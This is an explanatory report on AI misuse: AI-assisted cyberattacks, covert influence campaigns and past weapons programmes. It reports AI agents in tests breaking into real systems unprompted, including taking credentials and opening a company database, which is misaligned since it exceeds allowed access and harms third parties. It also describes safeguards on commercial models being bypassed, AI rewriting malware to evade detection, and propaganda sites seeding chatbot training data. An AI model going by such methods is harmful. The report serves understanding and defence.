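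The most serious allegation is also the least certain. On 4 December the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used an open-source AI tool to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department (IANS, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*, 2026). YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) identifies the tool as ARTEX and says that some of the intrusions remain unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026) says the significance of the breaches was unclear. The FBI issued a public warning the next day but did not say which agencies attackers had targeted or who was responsible (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

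The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, confirmed in early December that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack programs. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA did not give a number or distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

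ARTEX kept spreading after its developer removed it from the software site GitHub on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate security testers run some of these panels, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers. The continued spread shows that publishing an attack program is as hard to undo as publishing a model's weights.

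*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 open-source AI hacking programs, of which attackers are known to have used 14. Seven of those 14 have links to confirmed breaches. Microsoft connected one of the better-known programs, CyberStrikeAI, to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker gained access to subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the security firm TrendAI found the same program in attacks on Japanese targets, where it used 44 agents.

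Switzerland has acknowledged its first five attacks that used AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. This isn't a reliable success rate, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that works. India's national cyber agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that led to unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

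### Google's fully automated attack

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later, Google reported such an attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for patches to widely used web software, worked out which flaws they fixed, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement.

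Google found the system on an exposed server, together with data stolen from victims. Most of the apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google didn't name a group or state, but it inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. Someone still had to build the system and decide what it should attack, so "no human in the loop" applies only once it was running.

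Google believes this was the first such attack, but *AI Hacking Incidents* reports that AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of its cases. The two probably use different definitions. Anthropic also describes scheduled programs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with no human involvement, although people had directed the earlier break-ins.

Some attacks this year had no human attacker. During the summer, an OpenAI agent hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*. The model took passwords and other credentials and opened a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists other cases, including crude and apparently unsuccessful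 attempts by AI agents to hack Canada's national library and archives. These were accidents rather than misuse, but they show that current models can break into some real systems without a person guiding them to the victim.

### Attacks with open-weight models

The automated attack that Google reported is the closest known case to a major attack with an open-weight model. The attacker's system used several frontier models along with others, probably open-weight, that ran on the attacker's own machines. Google didn't name any of the models or say which did the important work.

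Criminals' descriptions of their models are unreliable. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers claimed to offer an independent model, was using commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

The lack of named cases is weak evidence that attackers avoid open-weight models. *AI Hacking Incidents* identifies the model in only 119 of its 289 cases, and a developer monitoring its own service can identify a model much more easily than an investigator examining a victim's network. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, has been available for download only since November, and attacks that use it may not come to light for months.

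### Speed, skill and autonomy

The best-supported claim about these attacks is that AI speeds up familiar kinds of attack and lets attackers pursue more targets. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another theft, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign reported by Google in which attackers took over a cloud system, then planned and carried out a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours. CISA also says that the new AI programs change the pace of attacks but not their methods or the flaws they exploit.

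However, none of these reports compares the same attackers with and without AI, so the size of the gain is unknown. The reported times also come from the fastest or most striking cases. Attackers who reach more targets don't necessarily break into most of them. Vapor Panda, for example, planted malicious software at fewer than 5% of the organisations it targeted.

It is less clear that AI lets unskilled people carry out serious attacks. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Anthropic's best example is the French-speaking activist, who worked alone, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic thinks such an operation would have needed many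 skilled people a year earlier, but nobody knows what this person could have done without AI.

Many of the other attackers were not beginners. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. State-linked groups carried out the largest ARTEX campaigns. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) reports that officials told the New York Times that AI was greatly strengthening low-level cybercriminals, but the hackers in that story were tied to China.

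Smaller cases provide better evidence about beginners. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes someone who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and seemed unable to write its essential parts without Claude. *AI Hacking Incidents* also includes two Japanese cases from early 2025 in which teenagers reportedly used AI to write programs for attacking companies, but it grades both as only "suspected". AI has probably helped some people carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't have, but there is no good estimate of how many people.

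There is now at least one real example of AI carrying out a whole attack, though only Google has reported it, and the known targets were websites, not well-defended networks. Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. In several of the most serious cases in Anthropic's report, people directed every step. Automation lowers the cost of each attempt, which can make it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too small to bother with.

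None of these attacks is publicly known to have caused physical damage. In the closest case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say that they ever did so. Skinner reports that officials blamed technical faults for most of the widespread computer outages in the United States in November.

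### Whether AI explains the rising numbers

| Year | Reported cases | AI carried out part or all of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Not given |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

These figures from *AI Hacking Incidents* show a rapid rise in published reports, but attacks may not have risen as quickly, because companies and journalists now look much harder for signs of AI. The list also includes fraud with faked voices and faces, which often involves no attack on a computer. All five entries for 2023 involve such fakes, although one helped an attacker get into a company's systems.

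AI carried out part of the attack itself in a growing share of reported cases. Extra attention to AI may not explain this growth, because it would also turn up more cases in which AI only gave advice. But investigators may be more likely to publish reports of autonomous attacks, so the reported share could be higher than the true one.

Counts of AI-assisted cyberattacks will become less useful as AI spreads. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, says it is now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way. If so, nearly every cyberattack is AI-assisted, and their number no longer measures what AI has changed.

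A better approach is to look for a change in attacks of every kind. Google counts zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's supplier knows about them. It found an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the jump. That percentage is probably too low, because attackers sometimes use several zero-days together, as they did with two in PaperCut print servers in late August. One unusual month is also limited evidence of a lasting change.

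Even if the rise is real, AI may not have caused it. Google hasn't shown that attackers found most of these flaws with AI. In May 2026, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day attack that Google believed a criminal had developed with AI. Defenders may also be getting better at noticing zero-days, partly because they have AI too.

Attackers sometimes seem to exploit a flaw very soon after it is disclosed. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports that researchers used language models to write working attacks on the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. However, attackers sometimes moved this fast before they had capable AI. In December 2021, they exploited a flaw in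 Log4j, a widely used piece of software, within hours of its disclosure. AI may make such speed normal, but a few examples can't show that the typical delay before an attack has fallen.

Much of the AI-written material is also useless. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

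Nobody appears to have published a reliable total for the money lost. The amounts in these reports are mostly ransom demands, and criminals ask for more than they get.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders benefited most clearly from the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave selected organisations time to find flaws before attackers had a similar model. In May, Google also found the AI-developed zero-day before the criminals could use it in a planned large-scale attack, and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

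The automated attack that Google found shows how dangerous it is to install security patches late. GLM-5.3 had turned published patches into working exploits in a test, but this attack did so continuously and against real websites. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to work from published patches than to search for unknown flaws. A large programme to write patches with AI could therefore protect organisations that install them within hours but expose those that take weeks.

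Hurried repairs can also cause disruption. In November, staff at the US National Security Agency lost access to a classified communications network during maintenance. According to the AI Incident Database's *Information security*, AI-assisted security research had reportedly prompted the maintenance.

Automated attacks make many requests very quickly and leave obvious traces, which Google says makes them easier to detect for now. The FBI says some attacks with ARTEX include the program's name in their network traffic. These reports fit GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress on evasion in tests.

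That advantage may not last. When security software recognised the Russian group's malicious programs, its AI agents rewrote them until they were no longer recognised. Detection used to set attackers back because people had to build new tools to replace the old ones. If AI can do that work in the background, defenders gain less from each tool they identify. They can still block the ways in that these attackers relied on most, such as stolen passwords, exposed services and equipment that nobody had updated.

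## Reports of real influence campaigns that used AI

Reports from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that governments and hired firms use AI for covert propaganda. They include many counts of posts and views but almost no measurements of changed beliefs or votes. Investigators can often show that a hacker broke into a network or copied a file, but showing that an influence operation changed anyone's mind is much harder, because readers may not remember a planted article and something else may have changed their opinion.

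### How investigators find campaigns

AI developers find influence operations partly by looking at what users ask their models to do. Some requests make an operation easy to spot. For example, Russians running a campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

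Developers and social networks also give each other leads. For example, a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian campaign in Africa. But operators often use several companies' models, so each developer sees only part of the work, and no developer can watch a model running on the operator's own computers. Governments used to help combine this partial information. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that three American agencies, including the FBI, have cut the offices that exchanged information on foreign operations with companies. A fall in reported campaigns could therefore mean only that fewer people are looking for them.

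An operation's output is what it publishes, its reach is how many people see it, and its effect is how much it changes their beliefs or votes. Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing material around the 2016 American election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At its height, the team published almost 1,000 pieces a week, about 2.5 per person. A language model could now write a week's output in minutes. The agency's material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone.

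The effect of the agency's campaign is still disputed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the agency's activity on Twitter. In that study, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That result doesn't cover Facebook, and the study's measures could have missed distrust, which the agency also wanted to spread.

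Operators' own reports are a poor guide to a campaign's effect because operators want to impress whoever pays them. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI instead rates many operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, a Category 3 operation spreads across several, and a Category 4 operation reaches mainstream media. The scale measures how far a story spreads, so an operation can reach Category 4 through a regional news site with few readers.

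### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The closest thing to a measurement of what AI adds comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles word for word from partisan sites and Russian state media. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant. The date is clear because some published articles contained notes generated by the model, including one about an instruction to favour Republicans.

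*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the site switched to AI. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI. Its operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the study used the busier period before that as its baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The researchers measured the range of topics with entropy, which is low when an article is about one subject and higher when it is spread evenly over many. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that the average article mixed more topics, but is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more. But the operators also began using a wider range of sources, which AI could translate or rewrite to suit the campaign. Articles about crime and guns became more common, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

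Wack and colleagues had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after it. Both sets made readers agree more with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were a demanding comparison because most were stolen from professional writers. The operators had more than doubled their output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

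The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so AI may not account for the whole increase. The study's readers were also paid, and it didn't measure how many people read the site without being paid. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look real enough to launder such stories.

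### The audiences of recent operations

OpenAI reported most of the best-documented cases since then, so these cases overrepresent operators who chose ChatGPT. The first four operations in the table are from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the fifth is from its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the sixth is from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and the last is from NPR.

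| Likely origin and target | Use of ChatGPT | Known audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Rybar network, worldwide | Wrote and translated posts and comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch | High 3 |
| Russia, against Western countries in Africa | Wrote articles and posts | One Facebook page had 3,000 followers, and African news sites ran articles | Low 4 |
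| Several countries, in defence of an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Wrote articles and comments | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some news sites ran articles | Low 4 |
| China, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Edited progress reports | At most four views per YouTube video and 108 per cartoon | Not given |
| China, against American data centres and tariffs | Wrote comments and made cartoons | Little or no response | 1 |
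| Russia, through a supposed think tank | Wrote promotional posts | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Iran, on its war with the United States | Wrote articles for seven invented authors | Almost 100 articles published, readership unknown | Not given |

In the Rybar case, one user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single request, and six different accounts on X each published one. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. Because AI had written all of them, OpenAI concludes that the size of each account's following probably affected reach more than the use of AI did. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, had made the same point two years earlier, telling Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem of getting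 material in front of people in a credible way.

Operators did better when they borrowed someone else's audience. The Iranian operation offered long articles to small outlets under false names, and the British-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of them. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher and one of the authors of the DC Weekly study, thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. AI may therefore help most with getting past an editor. (One of the other outlets, Daily Kos, ran its articles in a section where anyone can post without review.)

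NPR says one operation travelled further than any other OpenAI has found, but it owed little to AI. Russians pretended to be an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that honoured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles in the Second World War. A Polish outlet reported on one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The operation also ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that people in Latin America wrote much of the centre's material themselves, apparently without knowing who employed them.

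The think tank in the table, the International Burke Institute, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute says it is a genuine think tank, but Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who hadn't known the site was using her name. Here too, people used AI only to advertise something they had built by other means.

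Operations sometimes fake a public reaction and then report on it. The Diplomat (2025) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game, and then a long article about the "backlash" against the game. Comments and articles like these can satisfy a client even if no real player sees them.

### Open models and the harassment of dissidents

The campaign against Takaichi matters most for the question of wider access because ChatGPT's refusal to help didn't stop it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

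According to the user's reports, the programme was much larger, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it ran copies of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. This is one of the few documented cases of a state-linked operation using open-weight models for propaganda. OpenAI learned of the operation only because the user also asked a closed model for help with paperwork.

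Many of this programme's targets were Chinese dissidents living abroad. An operation can frighten someone into silence without persuading anybody else, so view counts leave out much of the harm. Operators spread a false obituary of one dissident with pictures of a gravestone. They claimed to have filed thousands of complaints to get another dissident's X account restricted, and when OpenAI checked, X had restricted it.

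### What GoLaxy says it can do

A Chinese company called GoLaxy appears to offer a more automated system. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, which the New York Times first reported in August 2025. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) traces the firm's origin to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy publicly sells analysis of public opinion. According to a copy of the Times report in the AI Incident Database, it also claims in the documents that it can reshape opinion for the Chinese government with a product called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System.

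GoLaxy's GoPro system is supposed to collect millions of pieces of data a day, build psychological profiles and run lifelike false personas. A Lawfare discussion with the Vanderbilt researchers links it to operations around Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. GoLaxy also held profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders, according to GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*. The profiles alone don't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign against these people.

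The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weak evidence that the product works, and no audience figures have emerged for GoPro. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the firm, though the documents indicate that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. GoLaxy's main selling point is precise targeting of individuals, the feature that added least in the persuasion experiments.

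### Getting chatbots to repeat propaganda

Some operators may no longer need people to visit their websites. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes the same articles on hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think the sites are meant for the software that collects web pages for AI companies. A model trained on enough of these pages may repeat their claims to people who would never have visited a Russian site.

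*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by the monitoring company NewsGuard in which ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The auditors asked specifically about those claims, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers contain Russian propaganda. The audit also didn't measure how many real users ask such questions.

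On 20 October 2026, during the American midterm campaign, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz in 2024. More than 850,000 people viewed it on the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

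A day is too short to retrain a model, so the chatbots had probably found the claim by searching the web. When a lie is new, few reliable pages discuss it, so a search returns mostly pages that repeat it. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. No one outside the companies knows how many voters asked the question during those hours.

Chatbots do much better with familiar falsehoods. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that they consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports another researcher's finding that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly right 92% to 95%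 of the time, but less often in Spanish.

Only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, but more people see AI answers because search engines now show AI summaries to people who didn't request them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which about 40% of voters had received election details this way, though just 1% considered AI their most credible source.

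### Three elections

The evidence that AI disrupted Romania's 2024 presidential election is thin, although the case is the usual example of AI disrupting an election. In December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which the little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. Intelligence documents released two days earlier described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, with about 25,000 accounts and paid influencers. The court mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in its ruling, but didn't establish which material AI had produced or how many votes it had changed. People can also pay influencers and coordinate accounts without AI. The case does show that strong suspicion of a hidden campaign can be enough to overturn a vote.

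In Moldova, the use of AI is better documented but looks minor. The Rybar network had links to a news outlet called REST Media. In August 2025, a month before the parliamentary election, one of the network's users gave ChatGPT a REST article accusing Germany of building up influence in Moldova, and asked it to write comments about the article. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article. OpenAI doesn't say how many people saw them. The pro-European governing party kept its majority, but this doesn't show that Russian propaganda failed, because nobody knows what the result would have been without it.

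In the 2026 American midterms, most of the known spending on AI-made political content was domestic and fairly open. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Researchers call the $137 million figure a low estimate because AI is hard to detect. One advert showed a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. Many of the adverts didn't disclose their use of AI, but this report doesn't count campaign adverts with known sponsors as influence operations.

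DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that, before the vote, officials and other sources warned that cooperation between Washington, the states and technology companies had weakened while AI made foreign influence easier. Evidence from after the vote is still scarce. Bode and Groome's account, published on 19 November, summarises a workshop held days before the election, and the research it describes concerns how people use chatbots and whether the answers are right. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes the Talarico video or any other AI-made material changed.

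### Why some researchers think the fear is overblown

Sceptics can cite nearly every operation above to argue that text was never the scarcest resource, so making it easier to produce mostly leads to more posts that nobody reads. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), an NBC News story, describes a study of nine established operations, some linked to China and Russia, by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. All nine had adopted AI, and they often used it badly. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, compared six countries, including Hungary, India and Nigeria, and found that politicians' use of AI for propaganda varied with local conditions. They criticise other researchers for often assuming that AI will transform propaganda everywhere.

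This fits the persuasion experiments, in which a chatbot could change opinions but had trouble finding people willing to talk to it.

The sceptics' evidence is limited because it covers only operations that someone detected. Clumsy operators are easier to detect, so the known operations may be less effective than the unknown ones.

### The argument about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2026 that they expect AI to remove the limits that held back earlier operations. The 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

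Current detection methods mostly look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as hundreds that post the same sentence within a minute. AI agents with their own slang, interests and daily rhythms would not leave that pattern. They could also try many versions of a message, keep the ones that work, and spend months making friends in a community before mentioning politics.

A swarm can influence people without winning arguments, because people often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If one operator writes nine of the ten comments under an article, a reader may think they have seen ten independent opinions when there were only two. Schroeder and colleagues present such harms as conditional, and accept that people might respond by relying more on trusted news outlets or moving to smaller groups.

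Better detectors would help, but a real protest movement can also look like sudden coordination. Suppose 1% of accounts are artificial, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 900 artificial and 4,950 genuine ones. If a platform suspended every flagged account, more than five in six of the accounts it silenced would belong to real people.

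No public case clearly meets the whole definition of an AI swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the danger in Africa, distinguishes swarms from campaigns in which people use AI to manage many accounts, and most of the operations described here are of the second kind. The nearest example may be a commercial service that Anthropic reported in April 2025. It used Claude to run more than 100 false personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. Its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of its content went viral. People still set the service's aims, however, and Anthropic detected it.

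The sceptics have the better evidence about operations so far. But that evidence can't rule out swarms, because they would be designed to avoid detection. The individual abilities a swarm needs already exist, though a new swarm's accounts would still start with few or no followers and need time to build an audience.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

To support their case, sceptics would need an estimate of how many artificial accounts go undetected. A platform could get one by thoroughly investigating randomly chosen accounts, instead of starting from those that already look suspicious. If very few were artificial, or if the artificial ones had almost no audience, the known cases would be a fair sample.

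Those who expect swarms to succeed would need to show that a swarm can both evade detection and change opinions. Researchers could test the first part by hiding simulated swarms in realistic data and asking detection teams to find them. Schroeder and colleagues propose simulations of this kind. To test the second, researchers would have to record what people saw on a platform, survey them before and after, and compare those who saw the swarm's posts with similar people who didn't.

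Such a study would have to be large. If about half of voters support a candidate, researchers who survey people once need roughly 39,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Surveying the same people twice reduces that number, but a study of a few thousand people could still easily miss an effect large enough to decide a close election. Researchers would also need platforms to share data on who saw what, but according to the Lawfare discussion, platforms have been cutting the teams that look for influence operations.

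## The record of weapons programmes and terrorist plots

Investigators can now study hundreds of AI-assisted cyberattacks and influence campaigns, but very few people have ever attacked anyone with a weapon of mass destruction. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that one in 5,000 terrorist attacks is biological. Nearly all the evidence about why attempts to use these weapons fail is therefore older than capable AI, but it can still show what the people who failed were missing and how much of that a model could have given them.

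### Aum Shinrikyo

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far. The cult began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After this humiliation, Asahara seems to have decided that his followers should bring about the end of the world themselves.

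The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production sites. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and sprayed the results around Tokyo and near two American naval bases. As far as is known, none of these attacks harmed anyone. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had.

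Aum got further with sarin, a nerve agent, than with bacteria. Its sarin attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), though sources differ slightly on the death toll. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and letters from its former leaders. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's virologist had little experience with bacteria. Its chemists could also buy what they needed on the open market.

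Aum's organisation added to its difficulties. Its leaders did much of the practical work themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. In 1990 police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992. CNAS reports that Danzig's team found the police "remarkably lax", but even their occasional attention repeatedly interrupted the work.

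A capable model could have corrected some of the cult's mistakes and answered many of the questions that a specialist in bacteria would have. Secrecy also kept the cult away from legitimate suppliers and outside experts, who might have reported it. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers can ask for advice without alerting anyone.

But Aum also ignored evidence it already had. Members who accidentally exposed themselves to the cult's own products stayed healthy, yet the cult kept spraying those products. Better advice would have done little for leaders who didn't want bad news, and it would not have removed their fear of the police.

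Bleek warns against taking too much comfort from this. Aum's incompetence accounts for much of its failure, and a later group may be more careful. Aum also kept trying for years after its first failures and eventually killed people with a different weapon. (Asahara drew his own conclusion from the biological failures: he decided that American officials had exaggerated the danger of such weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.)

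### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union struggled to produce an anthrax weapon even though it had advantages Aum lacked, including experienced weapons scientists and no need to hide from the police. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. The instructions also didn't suit the local equipment and conditions, and adapting them took three more years of experiments. The factory took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the original design.

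The Soviet programme eventually succeeded because the state could send its designers to Kazakhstan and wait for results. A secret group usually can't do either. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), a study of past programmes, found that information and expertise did not guarantee success, even for the two superpowers. The same obstacles held back South Africa's smaller programme and Aum, and secrecy made them worse by limiting who could learn from whom.

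The Islamic State falls somewhere between a cult and a government. At its height it governed and taxed millions of people in Iraq and Syria and had tens of thousands of fighters. But its chemical weapons were crude, and it killed far more people with guns and ordinary bombs.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Investigators concluded that the sender was an American biological weapons researcher, working alone, who had taken the anthrax from his laboratory. He already had the training and the material, so a chatbot could have given him little extra help.

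### Different weapons, different obstacles

AI can't make up for a missing material. In a study published in September 2025, Bajema and Zarka compared the three main types of weapon, using a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. They divided each weapons project into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery, and asked experts where AI would help.

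| Weapon | Main obstacles | Where AI could help most | What AI leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and the facilities to make it | Simulations and the design of components | The shortage of material, the cost and the need for experience |
| Biological | Skill in growing and handling living organisms | Early research and design | The difficulty of producing organisms and keeping them effective |
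| Chemical | Controlled ingredients, equipment and safe handling | Research, planning and purchasing | The need for skilled production, and the risk of accidents or discovery |

A rich group can still be far from building a nuclear bomb, as Aum was. Aum bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium there. Even if it had found some, it would have needed an industrial plant to enrich the uranium.

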